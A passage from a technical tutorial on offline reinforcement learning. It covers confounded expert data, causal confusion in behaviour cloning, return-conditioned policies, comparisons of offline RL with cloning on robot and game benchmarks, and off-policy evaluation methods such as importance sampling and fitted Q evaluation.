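Strict worst-case bounds soon become useless on longer tasks. If the expert chose evenly between two roads at each of ten forks, the lower bound on the success rate of any one route is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, even if every recorded run succeeded.

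A sensitivity model gives narrower bounds by limiting how strongly the hidden factor could have influenced the expert. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, limit the change in the odds of each action:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u))}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_\beta(a \mid s))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

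Here $u$ is the hidden factor, and $\Gamma = 1$ means that it did not influence the expert's choice. An expert who moves forward 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. With $\Gamma = 2$, the odds in any wind must lie between 0.75 and 3, so the probability is between 43% and 75%.

Suppose the expert sometimes misjudges the wind, so only 90% of recorded forward moves succeed. The Manski range for the success rate of always moving forward is then 54% to 94%, and setting $\Gamma = 2$ narrows it to 86% to 92%.

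This extra precision is only as reliable as the choice of $\Gamma$. The original corridor expert never moves forward in a bad wind, which violates the model for every finite $\Gamma$. An analyst who assumed a finite $\Gamma$ anyway, however large, would conclude that moving forward always succeeds, because a finite $\Gamma$ implies that the expert sometimes moved forward in every kind of wind, and every recorded forward move succeeded.

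Long horizons weaken conclusions even with a sensitivity model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes results from sepsis care and a trial with autistic children. Conclusions held even for values of $\Gamma$ above 5 when hidden information could affect only one decision, but the bounds became uninformative at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.5 when it could affect every decision. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) calculates tighter bounds than Kallus and Zhou's, but these also widen as the horizon grows.

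Other kinds of data can sometimes reveal the true effect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise during holidays. A program trained on the raw record may predict that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can help because they change ticket prices but affect demand only through those prices. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using stand-ins for the hidden factor. For example, a patient's other illnesses can serve as a rough measure of frailty. Both approaches depend on assumptions about how the extra variable relates to the hidden one.

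### When the learner sees too much

Extra information can also mislead a clone. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can accurately predict braking in the recorded data from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. But when the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered during training, the network would have to learn when to brake from the road.

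This is causal confusion, in which the clone treats a by-product of the expert's action as the cause of that action. The record is not missing anything relevant here, since the pedestrian appears in every image that matters.

The previous action can mislead a clone in the same way. Suppose an expert drives for 50 steps and brakes for ten consecutive steps in the middle. The action changes only twice, so a policy that repeats the previous action matches the expert at 47 of the 49 steps after the first, or 96%, but never starts braking when it drives on its own.

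De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in five tasks: MountainCar (driving a car up a hill), the Hopper robot and three Atari games. Clones with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it or failed completely. In the Atari game Pong, the extra input lowered the error on held-out expert data but also lowered the score in play, so choosing a policy by the usual validation error would have meant choosing the worse one.

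They also cite results from Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A clone that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy is to train one network that works with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find out which subset works best. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, so a simple linear model estimates how much each input helps. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs closed most of the gap. Asking the expert about states where different subsets led the network to different actions also helped on those two tasks, but not on the Atari games. Both the trial runs and the expert's answers provide information that is not in the fixed record.

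Later work looked for remedies that need less interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that copy the previous action. Because the source of the error is known, its method can work entirely offline. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find which inputs to hide. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to steer the clone towards relevant parts of the image.

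The problem extends beyond driving. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which programs learned a reward function from people's preferences between runs. The programs relied on irrelevant features even when they had many comparisons to learn from.

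History isn't always harmful, though. Lazzati and colleagues found that acting on an older observation improved cloning, and an old image alone gives little information about what the robot just did.

### Taking one's own action as evidence

A policy can also make wrong inferences from its own actions while it is running. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A sequence model trained on the expert's records to predict each item from the items before it therefore learns that opened boxes contain prizes.

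When the model chooses on its own, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats that choice as if the expert had made it and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

The mistake can persist after the model sees results. In their second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Let $\theta$ be the best machine, $a$ the one just played and $o$ the result. The mistaken and correct updates are

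$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The mistaken update includes $P(a \mid \theta)$, the chance that the expert would have played the machine the model chose. Suppose the model starts with 20% belief in each machine, plays machine 3 and loses. The correct belief in machine 3 falls to 7.7%, but the mistaken belief rises to 33% because the update counts the choice as evidence for machine 3, and this outweighs the evidence from the loss.

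Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs with each update. With the mistaken update, the model settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. With the correct update, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three.

This correction requires a model of the hidden fact, which is hard to get from demonstrations alone. If the learner's first action differs from the expert's, the rest of that recorded run no longer applies. Another run that begins with the learner's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve this problem. But the effect is small when observations quickly reveal the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, which continue text that includes their own earlier words.

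### Mistaking luck for skill

Return-conditioned policies, which may be unable to stitch runs together, can also fail because of chance, even when the record leaves nothing out.

Suppose a new set of drivers leaves 1,000 runs. Half take the main road and score 8. The other half take the bridge, which holds 90% of the time, so 450 score 10 and 50 score −100. If we ask a return-conditioned policy for a score of 10, it computes

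$$P(\text{bridge} \mid \text{return} = 10) = \frac{450}{450} = 1.$$

It therefore always takes the bridge, and its average score is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 100 = -1$. The data include the 50 collapses, but conditioning on a return of 10 excludes them. A method that averages the returns of each action would compare −1 with 8 and take the main road.

A modest target can fail too. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a choice where one action always gives 1 and two others are gambles. Among the recorded runs that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took a gamble whose average is −2.5. A policy that aims for 1 copies those proportions and earns

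$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a run reached the target does not change the probability of any next state, given the run's whole history up to that point. Their first version of the theory considered only the latest state and action, and they corrected it after other researchers found a counterexample.

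Their method, ESPER, groups runs by behaviour while removing information about luck from the groups. It then labels each run with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the bridge example, every crossing would get the label −1, so a policy aiming for 8 would take the main road. The table shows the best average scores, out of a maximum of 1, on three tasks with random events. Decision Transformer is the return-conditioned method.

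| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile game | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In the game 2048, the return-conditioned policy did no better when trained on all five million frames than on 5% of them. ESPER needs a fairly good model of how states follow one another, and its grouping step can be sensitive to training settings. Paster and colleagues found that ESPER performed about as well as Decision Transformer on the D4RL walking and running tasks, which involve little randomness, so those benchmarks do little to expose the problem.

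## Offline RL or plain copying on expert data

Offline RL often does worse than behaviour cloning on expert data, even when the record contains everything the expert could see and every score. Offline RL has more to learn from because behaviour cloning ignores the scores, but if the expert is perfect, theory rules out any general advantage for offline RL.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, prove this for data from an optimal policy alone, which means $C^* = 1$. They assume that a run's total reward is at most 1, as when a robot either completes its task or fails. For any learning method, there is then a problem with a deterministic expert in which the method's expected shortfall is at least of order

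$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,H}{N},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of recorded steps. Cloning's shortfall is never larger than this, apart from constants and logarithms, so no method can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

The shortfall comes from states missing from the data. For 50 states and 5,000 samples, the earlier limit of about 0.37% per step adds up to about 18% over 50 steps. In a missing state, an offline RL method has no recorded action, reward or next state to use, so it can only guess, as the clone does, and a wrong guess may lose the whole score. In the recorded states, the best choice is to copy the expert. Rewards therefore don't help in either kind of state.

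(The $H$ in the formula does not mean that cloning gets worse on longer routes. Since $N$ counts steps, $n$ runs of $H$ steps give $|\mathcal{S}|H/N = |\mathcal{S}|/n$.)

The bound treats all states as unrelated. A network that generalises across similar states may do better than the bound, but behavioural cloning can use the same network.

### Conditions that favour offline RL

Offline RL may have an advantage once $C^*$ is above 1, which can happen even if the expert never makes a mistake. Suppose 90% of recorded runs start at a north gate and 10% at a south gate, but the proportions are reversed when the policy is in use. For steps that occur only in runs from the south gate, the ratio behind $C^*$ is then 0.9/0.1, or 9.

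Kumar and colleagues recommend offline RL when starting states change like this. Why it should help is less clear if the expert is perfectly consistent, since a learner limited to recorded actions would then choose the same actions as the clone. Any gain must come from variation in the expert's actions or from how the network generalises.

A stronger reason to use rewards is that many choices hardly matter. In a navigation example, an agent crosses an open area, goes through a narrow doorway and crosses another open area to reach its goal. Many headings work in the open, but only a few avoid the wall at the doorway, which makes the doorway a critical state. Formally, a state is non-critical if it has a large set of actions that each lower the expected return by at most $\varepsilon/H$ compared with the best action, while its other actions are clearly worse. Choosing any of these good actions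 at all $H$ steps lowers the expected return by at most $\varepsilon$ in total.

In grasping, too, only some states are critical. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways and recover from most poor movements, but it must close its gripper precisely. On a path along a cliff edge, by contrast, every state is critical.

Suppose an imperfect expert picks a bad heading on 1% of the steps in the open. A clone that matches the expert's frequencies will pick at least one bad heading in about 39% of runs with 49 open steps. Offline RL can learn from the rewards that bad headings lead to worse results, and can choose any of the good ones instead.

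Kumar and colleagues prove that when each run has about one critical state, a policy-constraint method can do at least as well as cloning, up to constants. But the proof assumes that the record contains several samples of every action in every state. A consistent expert's record is far from meeting this assumption, so the result doesn't apply to the cart's 100 runs.

Noisy data can provide the missing variety. If a driver sometimes drifts onto the verge, the data will include some recoveries that work and some that end in a crash. A clone copies the drifting and both kinds of recovery, whereas offline RL can use the scores to tell the good recoveries from the bad. Kumar and colleagues show that if such data cover the best policy's states and actions well enough, the bound on offline RL's shortfall grows as $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for a clone given the same amount of expert data. This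 compares only growth rates. The shortfall can't exceed 1 here anyway, so a bound of order $\sqrt{H}$ does not by itself limit it any further.

### Tests on mazes, robots and games

Kumar and colleagues first tested these ideas on 10 × 10 grids, where reaching the goal scored 1 and stepping into lava scored 0. 10% of moves went in an unintended direction. The grids had one critical state, three critical states, or critical states everywhere. Cloning did best with optimal data and unchanged starting states. Offline RL did much better when the starting states changed, and its lead grew as the researchers mixed in more random data.

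They then compared cloning on larger tasks with CQL, which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. In AntMaze, a scripted expert guides a four-legged robot through a maze. In the drawer tasks, a robot arm must open a drawer and grasp an object inside, sometimes after clearing an obstruction. The data for each drawer task contain 5,000 successful scripted runs. In Adroit, people demonstrated tasks with a simulated hand. The table shows average success rates over three training runs.

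| Task, with expert data | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Large maze, varied starts | 1.3% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Drawer, unobstructed | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |
| Drawer, blocked by another drawer | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% |
| Drawer, blocked by an object | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% |
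| Hammering a nail | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Opening a door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Twirling a pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |

Tuned CQL clearly outperformed cloning on the drawer tasks. It also scored higher on the medium maze with fixed starts and the pen task, but by less than the variation between training runs. Cloning did better on the door task and the large maze with fixed starts. Neither method ever succeeded on a fourth Adroit task, moving a ball.

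The expert data for seven Atari games came from the last million steps that a game-playing program stored during its training. Tuned CQL beat cloning on five games, scoring 80 to 41 on Asterix. Cloning beat CQL on the other two, scoring 110 to 106 on Pong and 121 to 99 on Q\*bert.

Without tuning, CQL would have lost most of these comparisons. The researchers tuned it without running the policy, by watching its value estimates during training. If the estimates kept falling, they treated this as overfitting, randomly switched off 40% of the critic's units at each training step and kept an early version of the policy. If the estimates rose and then levelled off, they treated this as underfitting and applied a different correction. They gave cloning an unfair advantage by reporting the best version found at any point in training.

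The largest differences came from noisy data. On the drawer task with an object in the way, CQL trained on data from a noisy expert succeeded 85.7% of the time, compared with 14.5% for a clone trained on the same number of successful runs. On the other two drawer tasks, CQL succeeded 90.3% and 92.4% of the time with noisy data. With expert data, its success rates on the three tasks were only 23.5% to 51.9%, so changing the data helped more than changing the method. Noise did not help on every task. Replacing half of the Atari data with early exploratory play raised CQL's score on Asterix from 80 to 158 but lowered it on Breakout from 95 to 87.

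A score of 14.5% after 5,000 perfect demonstrations also suggests that the clone was weak. The clones chose one action at a time, whereas predicting several actions at once (action chunking) greatly improved cloning on the Libero robot tasks without using any rewards. Offline RL's advantage on the drawer tasks might therefore be smaller against a modern clone.

### Human demonstrations favoured cloning

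In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 200 demonstrations per task from one experienced operator and 300 from six operators of mixed skill. For two tasks, they also saved runs from different stages of training a reinforcement learning program. Every method received the same data, and the offline RL methods also used a reward for completing the task.

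| Task and data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube, machine data | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Moving a can, machine data | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Moving a can, one operator | 95.3% | 100% | 88.7% | 38.0% |
| Moving a can, six operators | 86.0% | 100% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Fitting a square nut, one operator | 78.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
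| Fitting a square nut, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |

BCQ, which limits the policy to actions like those in the data, did well on machine-generated data but worse than behavior cloning on human data. Cloning performed best with memory, which helps because people don't act only on what they currently see. But cloning outperformed BCQ even without memory.

One dataset should have suited offline RL particularly well, because it contained a successful and a failed human run from each starting position. But the simple clone succeeded 64.0% of the time, versus 44.7% for BCQ and 6.0% for CQL. The tuning procedure from Kumar and colleagues' later study might have helped CQL, but they tested it on different tasks.

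The design of a cloned policy can matter as much as the rewards. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score actions and then chose the action with the best score. Such a policy can switch abruptly from left to right, whereas a network that outputs an action directly tends to pass through the values in between. On human demonstrations of the pen task, their policy scored 2,586 and CQL scored 1,214, but on the hammer task their policy scored −133 and CQL scored 300.

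Even the ordinary clone that Florence and colleagues trained scored 2,141 on the pen task, nearly twice the 1,122 published for cloning alongside CQL's results. Comparing offline RL with only one version of cloning can therefore be misleading. In results from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, clones with diffusion policies performed about as well as many offline RL methods on D4RL.

### What limits the learned policy

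When offline RL does worse than cloning, researchers have usually blamed poor value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, considered two other possible causes. The method might fail to turn good estimates into a good policy, or the policy might behave badly in unfamiliar states.

To separate the first two causes, they trained value functions and policies in separate stages and varied how much data each stage received. If more data for the value function improves the result, for example, poor value estimates are limiting performance. Over 15,488 training runs in eight environments, how the policy was derived from the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. In a large maze with rewards only at the goal, however, value learning mattered more.

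Weighted cloning, the last step of IQL, often made poor use of the estimated values. It can only reweight recorded actions, and a few highly rated examples may dominate. A method like TD3+BC, which moves actions towards higher estimated values while penalising departures from the data, did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings, all except a robot manipulation task with camera images. On one walking task with varied data, it scored 191, while weighted cloning scored 99.

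Park and colleagues studied unfamiliar states by measuring how far each policy's actions were from those of a strong expert in training states, in held-out states from the same dataset, and in the states the policy reached when it ran. They then let the policies continue learning from new interaction on six tasks. On many of these tasks, the error stayed flat in the training and held-out states but fell in the states the policy visited. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance.

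The value failures in the Hopper experiments still matter, but the methods in this study already avoid that problem because they learn values without evaluating the new policy's actions. Offline RL and cloning share the remaining problem, and rewards recorded only on the expert's path do little to solve it.

Data covering a wider range of states can help. When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during data collection, offline RL generally improved on a maze task and the pen task, although the recorded actions became worse. *Offline Behavioral Data Selection* offers related evidence about cloning, from datasets in which near-expert policies had relabelled the actions, often in states reached by weaker policies. A random 1% to 5% of the data was typically enough to reach 90% of the performance achieved with the full dataset. On data from weaker policies, further reducing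 the cloned policy's error in the recorded states often improved performance little.

### Comparisons from 2026

Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that cloning remains the main technique in large-scale robot control. They built simulated robot tasks with scripted demonstrators that move somewhat like people and can produce up to 200,000 steps per second, so clones could train on a constant supply of fresh demonstrations.

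Even so, rescaling the inputs changed the success rate substantially, though the inputs contained the same information and the training and validation errors were almost identical. In one task where Park and Levine measured it, the error in states the clone reached in use predicted success better than those errors did. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore may not fix a clone's behaviour in new states, and the study did not test whether offline RL would.

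In a more direct comparison, *RoMAN-Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy by imitation, then trained it further on the same data with a version of IQL that gives more weight to action chunks with higher estimated values.

| Test | After imitation | After offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| MetaWorld, 50 simulated tasks | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| LIBERO, 40 simulated tasks | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Four tasks on a real robot | 57.3% | 81.5% |
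| Moving a can, six operators | 97% | 96% |
| Fitting a square nut, six operators | 80% | 85% |

Most of the LIBERO gain came from its longest tasks, where success rose from 85.6% to 92.2%. On the real robot, objects started outside the area the demonstrations covered. Success at picking up a beaker rose from 36% to 100%, which accounted for about two-thirds of the average gain. The last two rows use the human data on which BCQ and CQL did badly in 2021. Offline RL no longer makes the policy much worse on that data, but it adds little. The second stage also gave the policy additional training, so the gains may not all come from the rewards.

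These results are encouraging for offline RL as a second step after cloning, but they don't show that cloning is a weak alternative. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) considers offline RL better suited to large datasets of mixed quality than to robotics, where successful demonstrations are easier to collect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline RL study. If offline RL can't beat cloning, the data may contain too little information for improvement, or the critic may be overfitting.

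### Where the rewards come from

Demonstrations often come without rewards. The simplest remedy is to label each run as a success or a failure, as Mandlekar and colleagues did. But if every demonstration succeeds, the labels add little. Without discounting, every recorded action and state has a value of 1, so IQL weights each action by $\exp(\eta(1-1)) = 1$, which makes it equivalent to plain cloning.

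Discounting favors faster success. With $\gamma = 0.99$, success after 40 steps is worth 0.67 and success after 50 steps is worth 0.61. This could help when demonstrators work at different speeds. Wang and colleagues also added to each reward a share of the return that followed, which spread information about success to earlier steps. Runs with higher average returns got a larger share.

When only some of the data have reward labels, the unlabelled steps can be given a default reward of 0, but this can make good behaviour look bad. Suppose 100 labelled runs on the main road each score 8, and 300 equally good runs on it have no labels. With the default, the road's average falls to 2, and a fully labelled road that scores 5 looks better. The default can also make bad behaviour look better than it is, because an unlabelled crash worth −100 would count as 0.

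Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the rewards from the expert's behaviour. In its basic form, it looks for a reward function $r$ under which no policy earns more than the expert:

$$J_r(\pi_\beta) \ge J_r(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Many reward functions satisfy this, including one that is 0 everywhere, so the method needs a further assumption. A common one is that the expert chooses better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* describes IQ-Learn, which learns these "soft" Q-functions directly from demonstrations.

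The assumption can mistake a habit for a good choice. Take the driver who goes left 90% of the time for a score of 8 and right 10% of the time for a score of 10. The inferred difference in value is

$$Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}) = \log\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2,$$

although left is really worth 2 less. A policy that maximises the inferred values always goes left and scores 8, which is below the driver's own average of 8.2. With measured scores, offline RL could have corrected the driver's mistake. With rewards inferred in this way, it makes the mistake more often.

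The demonstrations constrain the reward even less away from the expert's path. Suppose two reward functions agree on the recorded route, where the rest of the run is worth 8. On the verge, the first gives 3 for steering back gently and −20 for steering back sharply, and the second gives the opposite, so the best action under one is the worst under the other. Leaving the road on purpose is worth at most 3 under either function, so the expert's driving is optimal under both. Both functions fit all 5,000 recorded steps equally well, and more demonstrations on the road would not show which is right.

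At the fork, a learner that assumes the expert is optimal can infer that the bridge is worth no more than 8. But this inference is reliable only if the expert knew how strong the bridge was, and it leads the learner to take the main road, as a clone would.

An assumption about the form of the reward could give the learner a goal on the verge. If the reward depends only on the distance from the centre of the road, for instance, the best action is the one that brings the cart back most quickly. That goal may generalise to new states better than copied steering angles. But the learner would still have to know which steering action achieves it, and the record contains no transitions from the verge.

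## Judging an untried policy without running it

A developer who has trained several policies for the cart must choose one before running any of them. The easiest test is to hold back some of the expert's runs and count how often each policy picks the expert's action. But this measures accuracy in the states the expert visited, and a policy's return depends on the states that policy reaches.

In the earlier 50-step example, a clone that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers loses 10.9 steps on average, while one that errs on 3% of steps but corrects every mistake immediately loses only 1.5. The first clone still scores higher on the held-out test, at 99% against 97%. The test also penalises a policy for improving on the demonstrator. The driver in the earlier example takes the better, right-hand road in only 10% of runs, so a policy that always goes right matches just 10% of the held-out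 choices, even though it earns a higher score than the driver.

Off-policy evaluation instead tries to estimate the return itself from data that another policy produced.

### Reweighting recorded runs

Importance sampling averages the recorded returns, giving more weight to runs that the new policy would produce more often than the expert did. Writing $R(\tau)$ for the return of run $\tau$,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_\beta}(\tau)}\,R(\tau).$$

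Both probabilities contain the same factors for the starting state and the world's responses. These cancel, which leaves a weight that depends only on the two policies:

$$w_{0:H-1} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate is the average, over the $n$ recorded runs, of each run's return multiplied by its weight. It is correct on average if the expert has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the same situation, but it can be extremely noisy.

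Suppose the expert takes the preferred action 90% of the time and the new policy always takes it. A recorded run counts only if the expert took the preferred action at all 50 steps, which happens in $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, of runs. Each matching run has a weight of $1/0.9^{50}$, or about 194. On average, there is about one matching run in every 194. The table shows what happens if every matching run scores 8.

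| Matches in 100 runs | Probability | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | Undefined |
| 1 | 31% | 15.5 | 8 |
| 2 or more | 9% | 31 or more | 8 |

The ordinary estimate averages 8 over many datasets, though no single dataset can produce an estimate of exactly 8. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which introduces bias but keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns. The weighted estimate looks perfect here only because every matching run has the same return. If returns varied and only one run matched, the estimate would be that run's return.

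A per-step version weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, w^{(i)}_{0:t}\, r^{(i)}_t.$$

If the cart earns a point at every step, the tenth point has a weight of only 2.9, and 35% of runs contribute to it. The per-step version doesn't help if the whole score comes at the end.

Doubly robust estimation starts from a learned Q-function and uses the weighted data to correct it. With $\hat V(s)$ as the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions, the estimate from one run is

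$$\hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\left[r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The bracket averages zero if $\hat Q$ is right, whatever the weights, and the corrections cancel any error in $\hat Q$ on average if the weights are right. For example, the driver with two roads might happen to turn right in only 7 of 100 runs, where 10 were expected. For a policy that always goes right, ordinary importance sampling then estimates a value of 7, although the right-hand road scores 10. With a learned value of 9, the doubly robust estimate is $9 + 0.07 \times 10 \times (10 - 9) = 9.7$.

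Human experts don't supply their action probabilities, so an analyst usually has to estimate $\pi_\beta$ too. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) finds that better-calibrated estimates of these probabilities improve importance sampling. Small errors multiply across steps, so estimating 92% instead of 90% in the cart example cuts the weight of a match from 194 to 65.

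A useful check is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. It equals $n$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single run has all the weight.

The expert takes the cart's shortcut with probability zero, so a run over the bridge would need a weight of $1/0$, which is undefined. All 100 recorded runs take the main road, which the new policy never takes, so their weights are all zero and the ordinary estimate is 0. A reader could mistake this for a mediocre score, but the true value may be anything from −100 to 10. Martinez-Taboada and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Mean Embeddings and Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that causal studies usually assume shared support, and that violations usually lead to wrong conclusions.

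### Predicting the return

Fitted Q evaluation avoids matching whole runs. It resembles fitted Q iteration, but the target uses the new policy's next action instead of the best one:

$$r + \gamma\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s', \pi(s')).$$

After enough passes, the analyst averages $\hat Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the starting states. For a policy that takes the shortcut, the target before the fork uses $\hat Q(\text{fork}, \text{bridge})$, which was never fitted to recorded data, so the estimate is subject to extrapolation error. Because the target doesn't take a maximum over actions, the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, unless training chose the policy because a similar network had already overestimated the value of the bridge.

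Model-based evaluation simulates the new policy in a learned model. The model can also be wrong about an untried action, but its typical problem is unfamiliar states. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so a small error can lead the simulated cart into states the recorded data doesn't cover, just as copying errors can for a behavior-cloned policy driving on a road.

Another approach keeps the reweighting but applies it to separate steps. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, describe an estimate that weights each recorded reward by the occupancy ratio, the same ratio that defines the coverage coefficient:

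$$w^\pi(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[w^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)\right].$$

This form applies to discounted problems without a fixed end. If the expert's departures from the preferred action are too slight to change where the cart goes next, both policies visit the same states equally often, and the ratio for every preferred action is $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. About 4,500 of the 5,000 recorded steps can then contribute, compared with half a run before.

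To get this benefit, the analyst has to estimate how often the new policy would visit each pair. One way is to use a balance equation, in which visits to a pair must equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The state must also contain everything relevant, or the method will combine steps that differ in ways that matter. The ratio for the bridge is still infinite.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints

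Every offline method has settings, such as the strength of its penalty, and training produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the policy. Choosing among these settings and checkpoints is another off-policy evaluation problem. Fitted Q evaluation has settings too, so choosing among evaluators raises the same problem.

In supervised learning, one would pick the candidate with the lowest held-out error. Van der Laan and colleagues explain why this fails for Q-functions. Let $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ be the exact Bellman target for policy $\pi$. The expected squared gap between an estimate and its one-sample target is

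$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}\left(r + \gamma Q(s',\pi(s')) \mid s,a\right)\right].$$

The first term measures error. The second measures the randomness of the next state, but its size also depends on the candidate Q-function, so a wrong candidate can score better than the correct one by assigning similar values to different outcomes.

For example, suppose a cart leaves a junction and is equally likely to end up on a good road worth 16 or a bad road worth 0. The reward comes at the end of the road and is not discounted.

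| Candidate | Junction | Good road | Bad road | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8 | 16 | 0 | 32 |
| Wrong | 8 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The wrong candidate has half the error, even with unlimited held-out data. Van der Laan and colleagues instead compare candidates in pairs. For candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, they average

$$(Q_i - Q_j)(s,a)\,\times\,\left[Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

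over held-out steps. If $Q_i$ is correct, the bracket averages zero at every state-action pair, so the product does too. In the example, the correct candidate gets 0 and the wrong one 8. Each candidate's score is its worst result against any rival, after subtracting a penalty for large differences, and the lowest score wins.

On the Hopper robot, this method often chose more accurately than LSTD-Tournament, a 2025 method that also compares candidates in pairs. On DeepOPE, a benchmark for off-policy evaluation, the two did about equally well. But comparing candidates in pairs can't replace data that was never collected, so it can't show whether 12 or 7 is the better estimate for the bridge.

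Ranking policies may be easier than estimating their returns. *DT²* (2026) argues that systematic errors in fitted Q evaluation tend to cancel in a comparison of two policies. This is plausible if both policies take similar actions, but it fails for the main road and the shortcut, because the data contain 100 runs on the main road and none on the shortcut.

Different evaluation methods can rank different policies first. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) gives a small example, comparing four policies for looking up insurance rules. Weighted importance sampling ranks a policy trained on preferences first, at −0.012 against −0.021 for IQL. Fitted Q evaluation ranks IQL first, at −0.17 against −0.34 for the preference-trained policy. Both methods rank CQL and the behavior-cloned policy lower. The study applied both methods to the training data, so even their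 agreement is weaker evidence.

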